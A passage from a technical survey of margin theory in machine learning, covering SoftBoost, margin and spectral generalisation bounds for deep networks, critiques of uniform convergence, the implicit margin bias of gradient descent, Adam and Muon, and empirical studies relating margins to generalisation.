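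The example is stronger evidence against AdaBoost than against the margin bound. A vote for h₁ alone has a margin of at least 0.05 on every correctly labelled example, so with enough data its bound approaches 10%, the share of wrong labels. The vote that minimises the exponential loss disagrees with half of the training labels, so its bound is at least 50%. The bound is therefore lower for the better vote, and boosting fails because it minimises the exponential loss instead of the bound.

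Researchers on the margin side therefore changed the objective. Warmuth, Glocer and Rätsch, in *Boosting Algorithms for Maximizing the Soft Margin*, proposed SoftBoost, which caps the weight of any one example. With a cap of 1/ν, the best vote in the two-player game between reweighter and voter maximises the average of the ν smallest margins instead of the minimum margin. With 10,000 examples and ν = 500, one mislabelled example can supply at most 1/500 of the total weight, however often the base classifiers get it wrong. The user has to choose ν, and a sensible value depends on how many labels are wrong, which is rarely known in advance.

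## What a margin is in a deep network, and the bounds built on it

A neural network with one hidden layer is a kind of vote. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed function, such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into a bounded range. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, and with two classes its sign gives the prediction. Dividing the output weights by A, the sum of their absolute values, turns the output into a weighted vote of the units. A negative weight on a unit counts as a positive weight on the same unit with its sign reversed.

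Bartlett's earlier margin bound covers such networks. It appeared in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996) and then in the journal version, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998). Up to logarithmic factors, the error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below θ, plus √(D/n), where D is the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points that the networks can label in every possible way with a gap of θ. The proof of AdaBoost's rate bounds D for votes.

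With k inputs and one hidden layer, D is of order A²k/θ². This is the d/θ² of the voting bound with d replaced by k, roughly the VC-dimension of a single unit, and θ replaced by θ/A, the margin after dividing by A. The expression does not include the number of hidden units, just as the bound for AdaBoost does not include the number of rounds.

Bartlett extended the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time, but D can then grow steeply with depth. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A, D is of order (cA)^(L(L+1))/θ^(2L) for L layers, where c is a constant. With cA = 2, the numerator is 64 for two layers and about a billion for five.

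### The output margin and the scale of the weights

Networks for several classes compute one score per class and predict the class with the highest score. The output margin on an example is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

output margin = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

If the scores are 5, 3.5 and −1 and the first class is correct, the output margin is 1.5. Unlike the voting margin, it has no upper limit.

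Most deep networks use ReLU units, which output a number unchanged if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Without bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each unit's sum, an L-layer network computes

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} … φ(W_1 x))

where φ is the ReLU function and W_i is the weight matrix of layer i. Doubling what goes into a ReLU unit doubles what comes out. If we double every weight matrix, the first layer's output doubles, the second's quadruples, and the final scores grow by a factor of 2^L. In a five-layer network, an output margin of 1.5 becomes 48 and every prediction stays the same.

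We therefore cannot infer anything about the error on new data from the raw output margin. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the raw margin in the denominator would be invalid, because scaling up the weights could push the bound towards zero.

Voting margins avoid the problem because we divide the votes by their total. A network needs a divisor that also grows by 2^L when the weights double. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, use two. The simpler one multiplies together the Frobenius norms of the matrices, where the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

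Frobenius-normalised margin = output margin × (√k₀/‖x‖) × (√k₁/‖W₁‖_F) × … × (√k_L/‖W_L‖_F)

Here k₀ is the number of inputs and k_i the number of units in layer i. The square roots keep the product near 1 for weights of the usual size, and dividing by the input's length ‖x‖ removes the effect of rescaling the input, for example by brightening an image.

The other divisor uses the spectral norm s_i of each matrix, the largest factor by which W_i can lengthen a vector. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that only rotates its input has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 31.6. A matrix with the same Frobenius norm that acts on a single direction has a spectral norm of 31.6. Five rotations in a row do not stretch anything, but five matrices of the second kind can lengthen a vector 32 million times. The spectrally normalised margin divides by the spectral complexity R:

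R = (s₁ × … × s_L) × ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

spectrally normalised margin = output margin × √k₀ / (R‖x‖)

The term b_i is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_i − M_i, where M_i is a reference matrix that we must fix before seeing the training data. Zero is a common choice. If every M_i is zero, doubling all the weights leaves each b_i/s_i unchanged, so R grows by a factor of 2^L.

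### Distances in the input and in hidden layers

The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point at which the prediction changes, so no smaller disturbance of the input can change the prediction. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, it is the absolute value of the score divided by ‖w‖ (Guo and Zhang, 2021, *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*), which is the margin used in support-vector machines.

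For a deep network the exact distance is too expensive to compute, but a first-order estimate is easy. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derive it by treating the scores as linear near x. If we move the input by a small step v, the gap between the scores of classes y and j changes from f_y(x) − f_j(x) by about v · (∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. The shortest step that closes the gap points directly against the gradient difference, so

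distance to a tie with class j ≈ (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖

The input margin is the smallest of these distances over all the wrong classes, and the wrong class with the highest score may not be the closest. Suppose one wrong class scores 6 points below the correct class, with a gradient difference of length 12, and another scores 8 points below, with a gradient difference of length 40. Dividing each score gap by the length gives distances of 0.5 and 0.2, so the class with the lower score is closer.

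The estimate also depends on how we measure distance. If we measure it by the largest change to any single pixel, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference's entries. For an image of 784 pixels with a gradient difference of 0.1 at each and a score gap of 6, the estimated Euclidean distance is 2.1, but changing every pixel by 0.077 in the right direction is enough to close the gap.

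The input margin needs no normalisation, because doubling the weights multiplies the score gap and the gradients by the same factor. Moving the input by a distance r changes the gap between two scores by at most √2 × s₁ × … × s_L × r, where s₁, …, s_L are the layers' spectral norms, so the input margin is at least the output margin divided by √2 × s₁ × … × s_L. A network can have a large input margin even when the product of its spectral norms is huge.

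Elsayed and colleagues apply the same formula inside the network by treating a hidden layer's output as the input to the remaining layers. These hidden-layer margins do depend on scale. If we double the first weight matrix and halve the second, the network computes the same function, but all distances at the first hidden layer double. Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, therefore divide the margins by the spread of the layer's outputs over the training set.

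### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every network and every θ above 0. If all inputs have length at most B, and up to constants and logarithms,

generalisation error ≤ (fraction of training examples with output margin at most θ) + BR/(θ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

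The number of units in a layer enters the bound only through a logarithm. The product of spectral norms in R limits how much the scores can change when the input changes. The other factor in R measures how far each layer's weight matrix is from a reference matrix, relative to the layer's spectral norm. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity as the reference, so that a layer that hardly changes its input adds little to this factor.

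The proof follows the voting proof, with a finite set of simple networks in place of the small votes. It replaces each layer's weight matrix with one from a finite list, again built by averaging a few random draws. An error made at one layer passes through all the later layers, and each can multiply it by up to its spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of these norms. The 2/3 powers come from dividing the permitted error e among the layers. If the logarithm of the size of layer i's list is c_i²/e_i², and the errors e_i must add up to e, the sum of the logarithms is smallest when e_i is proportional to c_i^(2/3), and it then equals (c₁^(2/3) + … + c_L^(2/3))³/e². The last step uses Rademacher complexity and the ramp function, as in Koltchinskii and Panchenko's bound for votes.

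Suppose a five-layer network has 1,000 inputs, four hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten classes. Every hidden matrix is a rotation, and the ten rows of the last matrix are perpendicular with length 1, so every spectral norm is only 1. The b_i are 1,000 for each hidden layer and 10 for the last, which makes R about 8,140. For inputs of length 1, the output margin cannot exceed 1.41. With 60,000 training examples, the complexity term is at least 23, even without its constants, and it cannot fall to 1 with fewer than about 33 million examples. Theorists call a bound of 1 or more vacuous.

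A PAC-Bayes proof gives a similar result. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a classifier with random noise in its weights, and they grow with the distance between the distribution of the noisy weights and one chosen before training. In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) add noise small enough that it rarely moves a score by more than a fraction of θ, so the bound also holds for the network without noise. A larger margin allows more noise, which reduces that distance. Bartlett and colleagues show that this bound is never better than theirs, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, it gives about 10,000 instead of 8,140.

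### What replaces the base class

In the voting bound, the complexity term is √(ln|H|) divided by θ√n, where the margin has already been divided by the total vote. In the network bound, the product of spectral norms corresponds to the total vote, and the second factor of R corresponds to √(ln|H|). In the example this factor is 8,140. Its square, 66 million, is a larger measure of complexity than the number of weights in the network, which is only about 4 million.

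Training does not change AdaBoost's base class H, so two votes over H differ only in their margins. A network, however, learns its features, so we have to compute the second factor from the trained weights. Two networks with equal output margins and equal products of spectral norms can therefore have very different bounds. The same difficulty arose when arc-gv reached larger margins than AdaBoost by using deeper trees, but in a network every layer can change in this way.

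The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues shows that no proof can avoid the product of spectral norms if that product is the only constraint on the networks. The lower bound does not contain the upper bound's second factor, so better proofs may reduce that factor.

### Disturbing all the layers at once

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid the product by changing the definition of the margin. They allow a disturbance v_i at every layer, scaled by the length of that layer's input:

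h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + v_i ‖h_{i−1}‖

The all-layer margin of an example is the smallest √(‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_L‖²) for which the perturbations v₁, …, v_L make the network misclassify the example. The margin is 0 if the network already misclassifies it. For a linear classifier and inputs of length 1, the all-layer margin equals the output margin.

For networks that fit all the training data, Wei and Ma prove that, up to logarithms and smaller terms, the generalisation error is at most

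(C₁ + … + C_L)/√n × √(average over the training examples of 1/m²)

where m is an example's all-layer margin and C_i measures the complexity of layer i. The complexities add up instead of multiplying. Suppose we replace each layer of a network with a slightly different one. Whatever change this makes at layer i, a disturbance v_i can undo it on the spot, before later layers enlarge it. The all-layer margin therefore changes by no more than the combined size of the layer changes. The output margin has no such protection, because an early change can grow at every step.

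The all-layer margin is hard to compute, so Wei and Ma bound it from below. For smooth activation functions, it is at least roughly the output margin divided by √(Σ (J_i ℓ_{i−1})²), where J_i is how strongly the scores respond to a change at layer i on that example, and ℓ_{i−1} is the length of the previous layer's output. J_i can still grow exponentially with depth, but only if the direction one layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next stretches most. Bounds that use the product of spectral norms assume this worst case everywhere, but the values of J_i measured in trained networks are much smaller.

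### Bounds that grow with the training set

The most damaging objection to these bounds is that they can grow with the number of training examples, n, even as the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when 99% of the training examples had an output margin of at least 10. As n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues, with θ = 10, rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times the data would reduce the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

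The bounds rose with the number of training examples n because the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which outweighed the √n in the denominator. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behaved better with larger batches. But even a crude parameter-counting bound shrinks as the training set grows, and the norm-based bounds were meant to improve on it.

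They then argued that the problem is uniform convergence, the proof method behind all these bounds. A uniform bound has to hold for every classifier in some set, as the voting theorem does for all votes over H. Their simplest counterexample uses a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which form the vector 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and D coordinates of random noise with a squared length of about 32. The learner's weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

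On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the margin and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one new example in 10,000. The weight vector contains a copy of each training example's noise, which adds 32 to that example's margin and brings it to about 36.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the margins to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole altered set wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the altered set is as likely a sample as the original. A uniform bound must also hold for the classifier on such samples, so it has to allow for a gap of almost 1 between training error and true error, even if it covers only classifiers that the learner actually produces and that have tiny errors.

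The usual margin bound for linear classifiers fails in the same example. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the complexity term is about 0.94 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a network trained to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The network's test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with small distortions around the training points.

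### Two replies

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be from the true error in either direction. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit penalties on the weights. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) argues that uniform convergence can still bound part of the gap between training error and true error. It introduces a surrogate, a second predictor that stays close to the trained one but belongs to a simpler set. The gap for the trained predictor is then the gap for the surrogate plus the differences between the two predictors' errors on the training data and on new data. For linear regression with noisy labels, the surrogate is the fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The paper also handles a simplified version of Nagarajan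 and Kolter's example this way. The approach needs a separate argument that the two predictors agree on new data, and nobody has a general one for deep networks used in practice.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the margin to explain generalisation without uniform convergence. It studies a linear problem like the one above and a two-layer network, both with input dimension at least a constant multiple of n. When the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, every classifier whose margin is close to the largest possible has almost no error on new data, but some classifiers with half the largest possible margin fail badly.

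In some problems, a classifier with nearly the maximum margin makes almost no errors on new examples, while one with half the maximum margin can err on half of them. No bound proportional to 1/θ, where θ is the margin, can reflect this difference. Such a bound must be at least 1/2 at half the maximum margin, and doubling the margin only halves it, so it is still at least 1/4 for the classifier that makes almost no errors. In these problems the margin explains why the classifier works only when it is nearly maximal, which is hard to check in a deep network because we rarely know the maximum.

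### The bounds in 2025 and 2026

The spectral bound is still not numerically useful. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) computed it for networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, alongside an estimate of the VC-dimension and their own new measure.

| Units in most hidden layers | Test minus training error | Spectral bound | VC-dimension estimate | Li and Xu's measure |
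|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05% | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁷ |
| 512 | 1.86% | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁷ |
| 4,096 | 2.10% | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁷ |

Their measure replaces norms with a count of the directions each layer's outputs occupy. In the widest network, the last six hidden layers have 4,096 units each but use only about 12 to 22 directions. The measure falls as the networks get wider, while the other two end up higher. It is still far too large to guarantee anything. The error gap it allows is about the square root of the measure divided by n, which is 28 for 60,000 images even in the best case. Li and Xu's version for training data alone also depends on a condition they have not been able to verify for real networks.

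Two other recent papers refine the norm-based bounds. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) extends the noise argument. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) gives bounds for transformers, with versions that assume a limit on the Frobenius norm, the rank, or only the spectral norm of the weights.

Non-vacuous bounds for deep networks exist, but they came from other methods. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy adjusted a trained network to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly, and the guarantee applies to the adjusted network with noise in its weights. Later researchers compressed the network before computing a bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) removes the need for such changes. The scale of the weights is a problem for PAC-Bayes bounds too, since doubling the weights in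 one layer and halving them in the next can change the bound without changing the network's function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) studies whether correcting for this makes the bounds tighter.

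## Ordinary training of networks already enlarges margins

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data perfectly, and some of them do much better on new data than others. The training algorithm determines which one we get, and its preference for some of these settings over others is called its implicit bias. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, this bias is towards large margins, for much the same reason as with AdaBoost's exponential loss.

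Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e^−s), where s is the score in favour of the correct label. At s = 5 this is 0.0067, almost exactly e^−5. The loss never reaches zero, so an example the network already gets right keeps influencing the weights.

### Linear classifiers

Suppose some linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. We can write a linear classifier's weight vector w as a length c times a unit vector u, and only u affects the predictions. Let m_i be the distance of example i from the boundary, negative if the example is on the wrong side. Once all the scores are large, the total loss is close to the sum of e^(−c·m_i), so it can approach zero only if every m_i is positive and c grows without limit.

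As c grows, the smallest margin dominates the sum. For two examples with margins of 1 and 2, the terms are 0.37 and 0.14 at c = 1. At c = 10 they are 0.000045 and 0.000000002, so the closer example accounts for more than 99.99% of the loss. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to w, with each input multiplied by its label and approximately by its term in the loss. Late in training, almost all of what is added therefore comes from the closest examples. The direction of w tends to a combination of those examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that defines the support-vector machine's solution.

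*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) turned this argument into a theorem. After t steps the weight vector is ŵ ln t plus a remainder, which stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the direction with the largest possible minimum margin. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, without a penalty on the weights. With more than two classes, training with cross-entropy leads to the multi-class support-vector machine solution in the same way.

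The score of the closest examples grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps, because the steps shrink with the loss. When that score is s, a step raises it by an amount proportional to e^−s, so each further unit of score takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. As the score grows, the loss falls like 1/t.

The theorem requires a loss that falls exponentially. If the loss were 1/s² instead, the example with margin 2 would contribute 20% of the total loss however large c became, so the closest examples would never dominate. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) showed that losses with such slowly falling tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

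### What the slow rate means in practice

The bounded remainder matters less as ln t grows, so the smallest margin approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/ln t. Halving the remaining gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. Between a thousand and a million steps, the training loss falls by a factor of a thousand, so a tiny loss does not mean that the margin has stopped growing. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient speeds this up. For the exponential loss, the gap then shrinks like ln(t)/√t, which is 0.014 after a million steps, compared with 0.072 for 1/ln t.

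Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network without weight penalties on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell, which the theory explains. If the maximum-margin classifier gets a held-out example wrong, the score on that example becomes more negative as the weights grow, so its loss increases like ln t. These growing losses can raise the total loss even as the number of mistakes falls. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the validation error instead of the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

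The usual explanation for why generalisation keeps improving after a perfect fit to the training data combines this theorem with a margin bound. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives this explanation for linear classifiers with more input dimensions than training examples. Infinitely many directions fit the data in this setting, gradient descent converges towards the one with the largest margin, and a margin bound limits that classifier's error. The same reasoning applies to the last layer of a multi-class network once the features entering that layer stop changing. Training with cross-entropy then keeps moving the layer towards the multi-class maximum margin, so a multi-class margin bound keeps falling after the training error has reached zero.

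The CIFAR-10 run gives this account little support. Of the 3.5-point fall in validation error, 3.3 points came before epoch 400, while training error was still falling. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when training error was zero, validation error fell by only 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. AdaBoost's test error on the letter data, by contrast, fell from 8.4% to 3.1% after its training error reached zero. The theory does predict small gains this late, since doubling the number of steps from one million to two million raises ln t by only 5%, but a gain of two images is indistinguishable from chance.

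### Networks whose scores scale with their weights

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed networks that scale like the L-layer ReLU networks without bias terms, where doubling all the weights multiplies the scores by 2^L. Theorists call such networks homogeneous. They normalise the smallest output margin by dividing it by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of all the weights taken together. They also define a smoothed version:

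smoothed margin = ln(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L

The loss here is the sum of e^−s over the training examples. The smoothed margin is never above the normalised margin, and it is at most ln(n)/‖θ‖^L below it, so the two converge as the weights grow.

Lyu and Li proved that once the loss is below 1, which means every training example is classified correctly, the smoothed margin never decreases. Their proof splits each small movement of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. Lengthening multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so it leaves the normalised margin unchanged and can only raise the smoothed margin. Turning lowers the loss without changing the length, so it raises ln(1/loss), the numerator of the smoothed margin, while the denominator stays fixed. The smoothed margin therefore keeps rising as long as the direction is changing. For ReLU networks,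 the theorem applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

On MNIST the normalised margin grew slowly. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks for 10,000 epochs with a constant learning rate (step size), and the margin reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10^−800, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. Longer training also made the networks noticeably harder to fool with small changes to the input, on both training and test images.

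Most modern networks are not exactly homogeneous, because they have bias terms, residual connections or smoother activation functions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to many of them. It covers networks with a leading part that scales as the M-th power of the weights, plus terms that grow more slowly. As the weights grow, the leading part dominates, the normalised margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. The theorem assumes the exponential loss and applies only once the training loss is small enough relative to the slower-growing terms, which is a stricter condition than a perfect fit.

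### The limit need not have the largest margin

For a linear classifier, gradient descent finds the largest possible margin. For homogeneous networks, Lyu and Li proved only that the limit is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of maximising the margin. Every solution with the largest margin is a KKT point, but other points can be too, just as a function can be flat at a point that is not its maximum.

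*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) showed that the limit of training may not even have the largest margin among nearby solutions. One of its examples uses a network with two hidden ReLU units and two training inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. Suppose that at the start the first unit is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second unit is active on neither. The second unit outputs 0 on all the training data, so it receives no gradient and never changes.

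The first unit has to classify both inputs by itself. Its weights converge to the direction (0, 1), which is 76 degrees away from each input, and the normalised margin tends to 0.125. If each unit pointed at a different input, the margin would be 0.258. Even a slight move towards that arrangement increases the margin, so the limit is not a local optimum. The ratio of the larger margin to the smaller can be arbitrarily large if the inputs point in nearly opposite directions.

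With random starting weights, this network begins in such a state only about 0.6% of the time, and less often if it is wider or the inputs are more nearly opposite. But Vardi and colleagues also found failures in which every hidden unit has non-zero weights. Fully connected linear networks of any depth are guaranteed to converge to the largest possible margin. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum if no training example gives any hidden unit an input of exactly zero. Convolutional networks, which share weights, can fail even then.

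### Each algorithm enlarges its own margin

A normalised margin depends on how we measure the size of the weights, and the training algorithm determines which measure is relevant. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) showed that, for linear classifiers and any such measure of size, the weights converge to the direction with the largest minimum margin relative to that measure.

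The differences appear even with a single training example, such as one with input (2, 1) and label +1. Coordinate descent, the procedure behind AdaBoost, changes only the first weight, because that lowers the loss faster. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of the input. Sign descent changes both weights by the same amount, because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

| Algorithm | Measure of the weights' size | Final direction | Score on a new input (−1, 1.5) |
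|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute values | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (2, 1) | −0.5 |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute value | (1, 1) | +0.5 |

Each algorithm finds the largest margin by its own measure, but they give different answers for the new input, and we cannot tell from the margins which is right.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for deep networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam resembles sign descent. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that both methods reach the largest margin relative to the largest absolute weight, for linear models trained with cross-entropy and a falling learning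 rate. Their proof omits Adam's stability constant, a small number such as 10^−8 that prevents division by zero. In their experiments with the constant, Adam first moved towards this margin, and turned towards the largest margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights only after the gradients had become tiny.

Muon, a recent optimiser for large language models, treats the gradient of each layer as a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. This corresponds to measuring each layer by its spectral norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extended the results for Adam and Muon from linear models to homogeneous networks with smooth activations, again with falling learning rates. Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks to separate even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest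 Euclidean margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest margins relative to the largest absolute weight, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) found that Adam behaves differently with a constant learning rate in networks of three or more layers. The gradients then shrink so fast that the running average of their squares comes mainly from large gradients early in training, so the relative step sizes of the weights freeze at values that depend on the starting point. Adam still approaches a KKT point of a margin problem, but the problem uses a weighted Euclidean norm whose weighting differs from run to run. For linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that no fixed norm describes the bias of all runs. In experiments with three-layer ReLU networks, the margin relative to the largest absolute weight was highest when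 the learning rate fell like t^−0.7. With constant or slowly falling learning rates, it was small and kept decreasing.

The number of examples in each step can also affect which margin an optimiser favours. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the largest Euclidean margin if it uses one example per step. The margin favoured by sign descent with momentum does not depend on batch size.

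Muon's spectral bias also depends on an idealised version of the algorithm. To save time, practical implementations approximate the change to the singular values with five rounds of a polynomial formula, and they add a stability constant of 10^−7. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that for linear classifiers this version converges to the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does. This happens because the update is approximately a multiple of the gradient once the gradient is far smaller than the constant. The five rounds multiply small singular values by about 485, so the gradient has to be well below 2 × 10^−10 before this approximation holds. Few practical runs reach gradients that small, so the theorem may have little relevance to the networks people use.

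None of these results shows that one kind of margin gives a lower test error. Both Fan and colleagues and Gronich and Vardi compare margins on the training data in their experiments. Gronich and Vardi say it is still an open question when an informed choice of optimiser would improve generalisation.

### When a large margin carries little information

In very high dimensions, minimising the squared loss by gradient descent can produce the maximum-margin classifier. The support-vector machine finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, finds the shortest vector that gives every example a score of exactly 1. The two solutions are the same if all the training examples are equally close to the support-vector machine's boundary. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized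 regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) studies when this happens.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with 100,000 independent random features of variance 1. Each input has a squared length of about 100,000, while the inner product of two different inputs is typically only about 316. The inputs are almost perpendicular, so each needs its own positive share of the weight vector to reach a score of 1. The other 999 examples change that share by only about 10%, so a share would have to fall ten standard deviations to become negative. All the examples are therefore support vectors. The hinge loss of the support-vector machine and the squared loss yield the same classifier, and cross-entropy converges to it too.

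The size of the margin then depends mostly on the noise. With random labels, the largest minimum margin in this example is about √(100,000/1,000), or 10, and the classifier does no better than chance on new examples. If one more feature always equals 5.5 times the true label, the maximum-margin classifier gets only about one new example in 800 wrong, but its margin is 11.4, just 14% larger. The usual margin bound for linear classifiers has a complexity term of about 1 with random labels and 0.88 with the added feature, before constants, so it guarantees almost nothing in either case.

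### Cross-entropy as a baseline

In experiments that compare a margin-promoting loss with ordinary cross-entropy, the cross-entropy network's margins also tend to grow once it has fitted the data, so it is not a control without margin maximisation. Weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights, does not remove this effect. As the penalty approaches zero, the normalised margin of the network that minimises the penalised cross-entropy approaches the largest possible value, by the same argument that applies to a capped total vote in boosting.

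If the two losses give the same test error, their networks may have reached similar margins. If the errors differ, the cause may be the size of the margins, the kind of margin, or some other effect of the loss on training. Experimenters therefore need to measure the normalised margins of both networks and match the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and training length, since each of these can change the margins even when the loss stays the same. Replacing cross-entropy with the squared loss does not guarantee a cleaner control, because in high dimensions it can produce the same maximum-margin classifier.

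## Do networks with larger margins generalise better? Measurements

The margin bounds for deep networks are too loose to predict an error rate, but margins might still show which of two networks will do better on new data. Researchers have tested this by training many networks with different settings and comparing their margins on the training data with their test performance. Because the margins result from training and are not set by the researchers, a correlation can't by itself show that larger margins cause better generalisation.

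Most of the studies compare margins with the generalisation gap, the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy. If every network fits the training data perfectly, ranking the networks by gap gives the same order as ranking them by test error.

### True and random labels

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky made an early comparison in the 2017 paper that introduced the spectral bound. They trained a convolutional network, AlexNet, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. A large network can fit both, but after training on random labels it classifies new images no better than chance. The distribution of spectrally normalised training margins was also much closer to zero for the network trained on random labels.

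This agrees with the bound, but it is an easy test. The two networks have very different test errors, and random labels change much about training besides the margins. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that conclusions from such artificial sets of networks may not hold for typical ones. Farhang and colleagues later reversed the ordering by controlling the margins.

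### Margins in the hidden layers

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* used three pools of networks: 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 216 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Within each pool, the networks differed in width, type of normalisation, weight decay and other settings.

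For each correctly classified training image, the method estimates the distance to the decision boundary at the input and at three hidden layers, and divides this distance by the spread of that layer's outputs. Five numbers, including the median and quartiles, summarise the distribution at each layer. A linear formula then predicts the generalisation gap from the logarithms of all 20 numbers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the gap that the formula explains, on networks not used to fit it.

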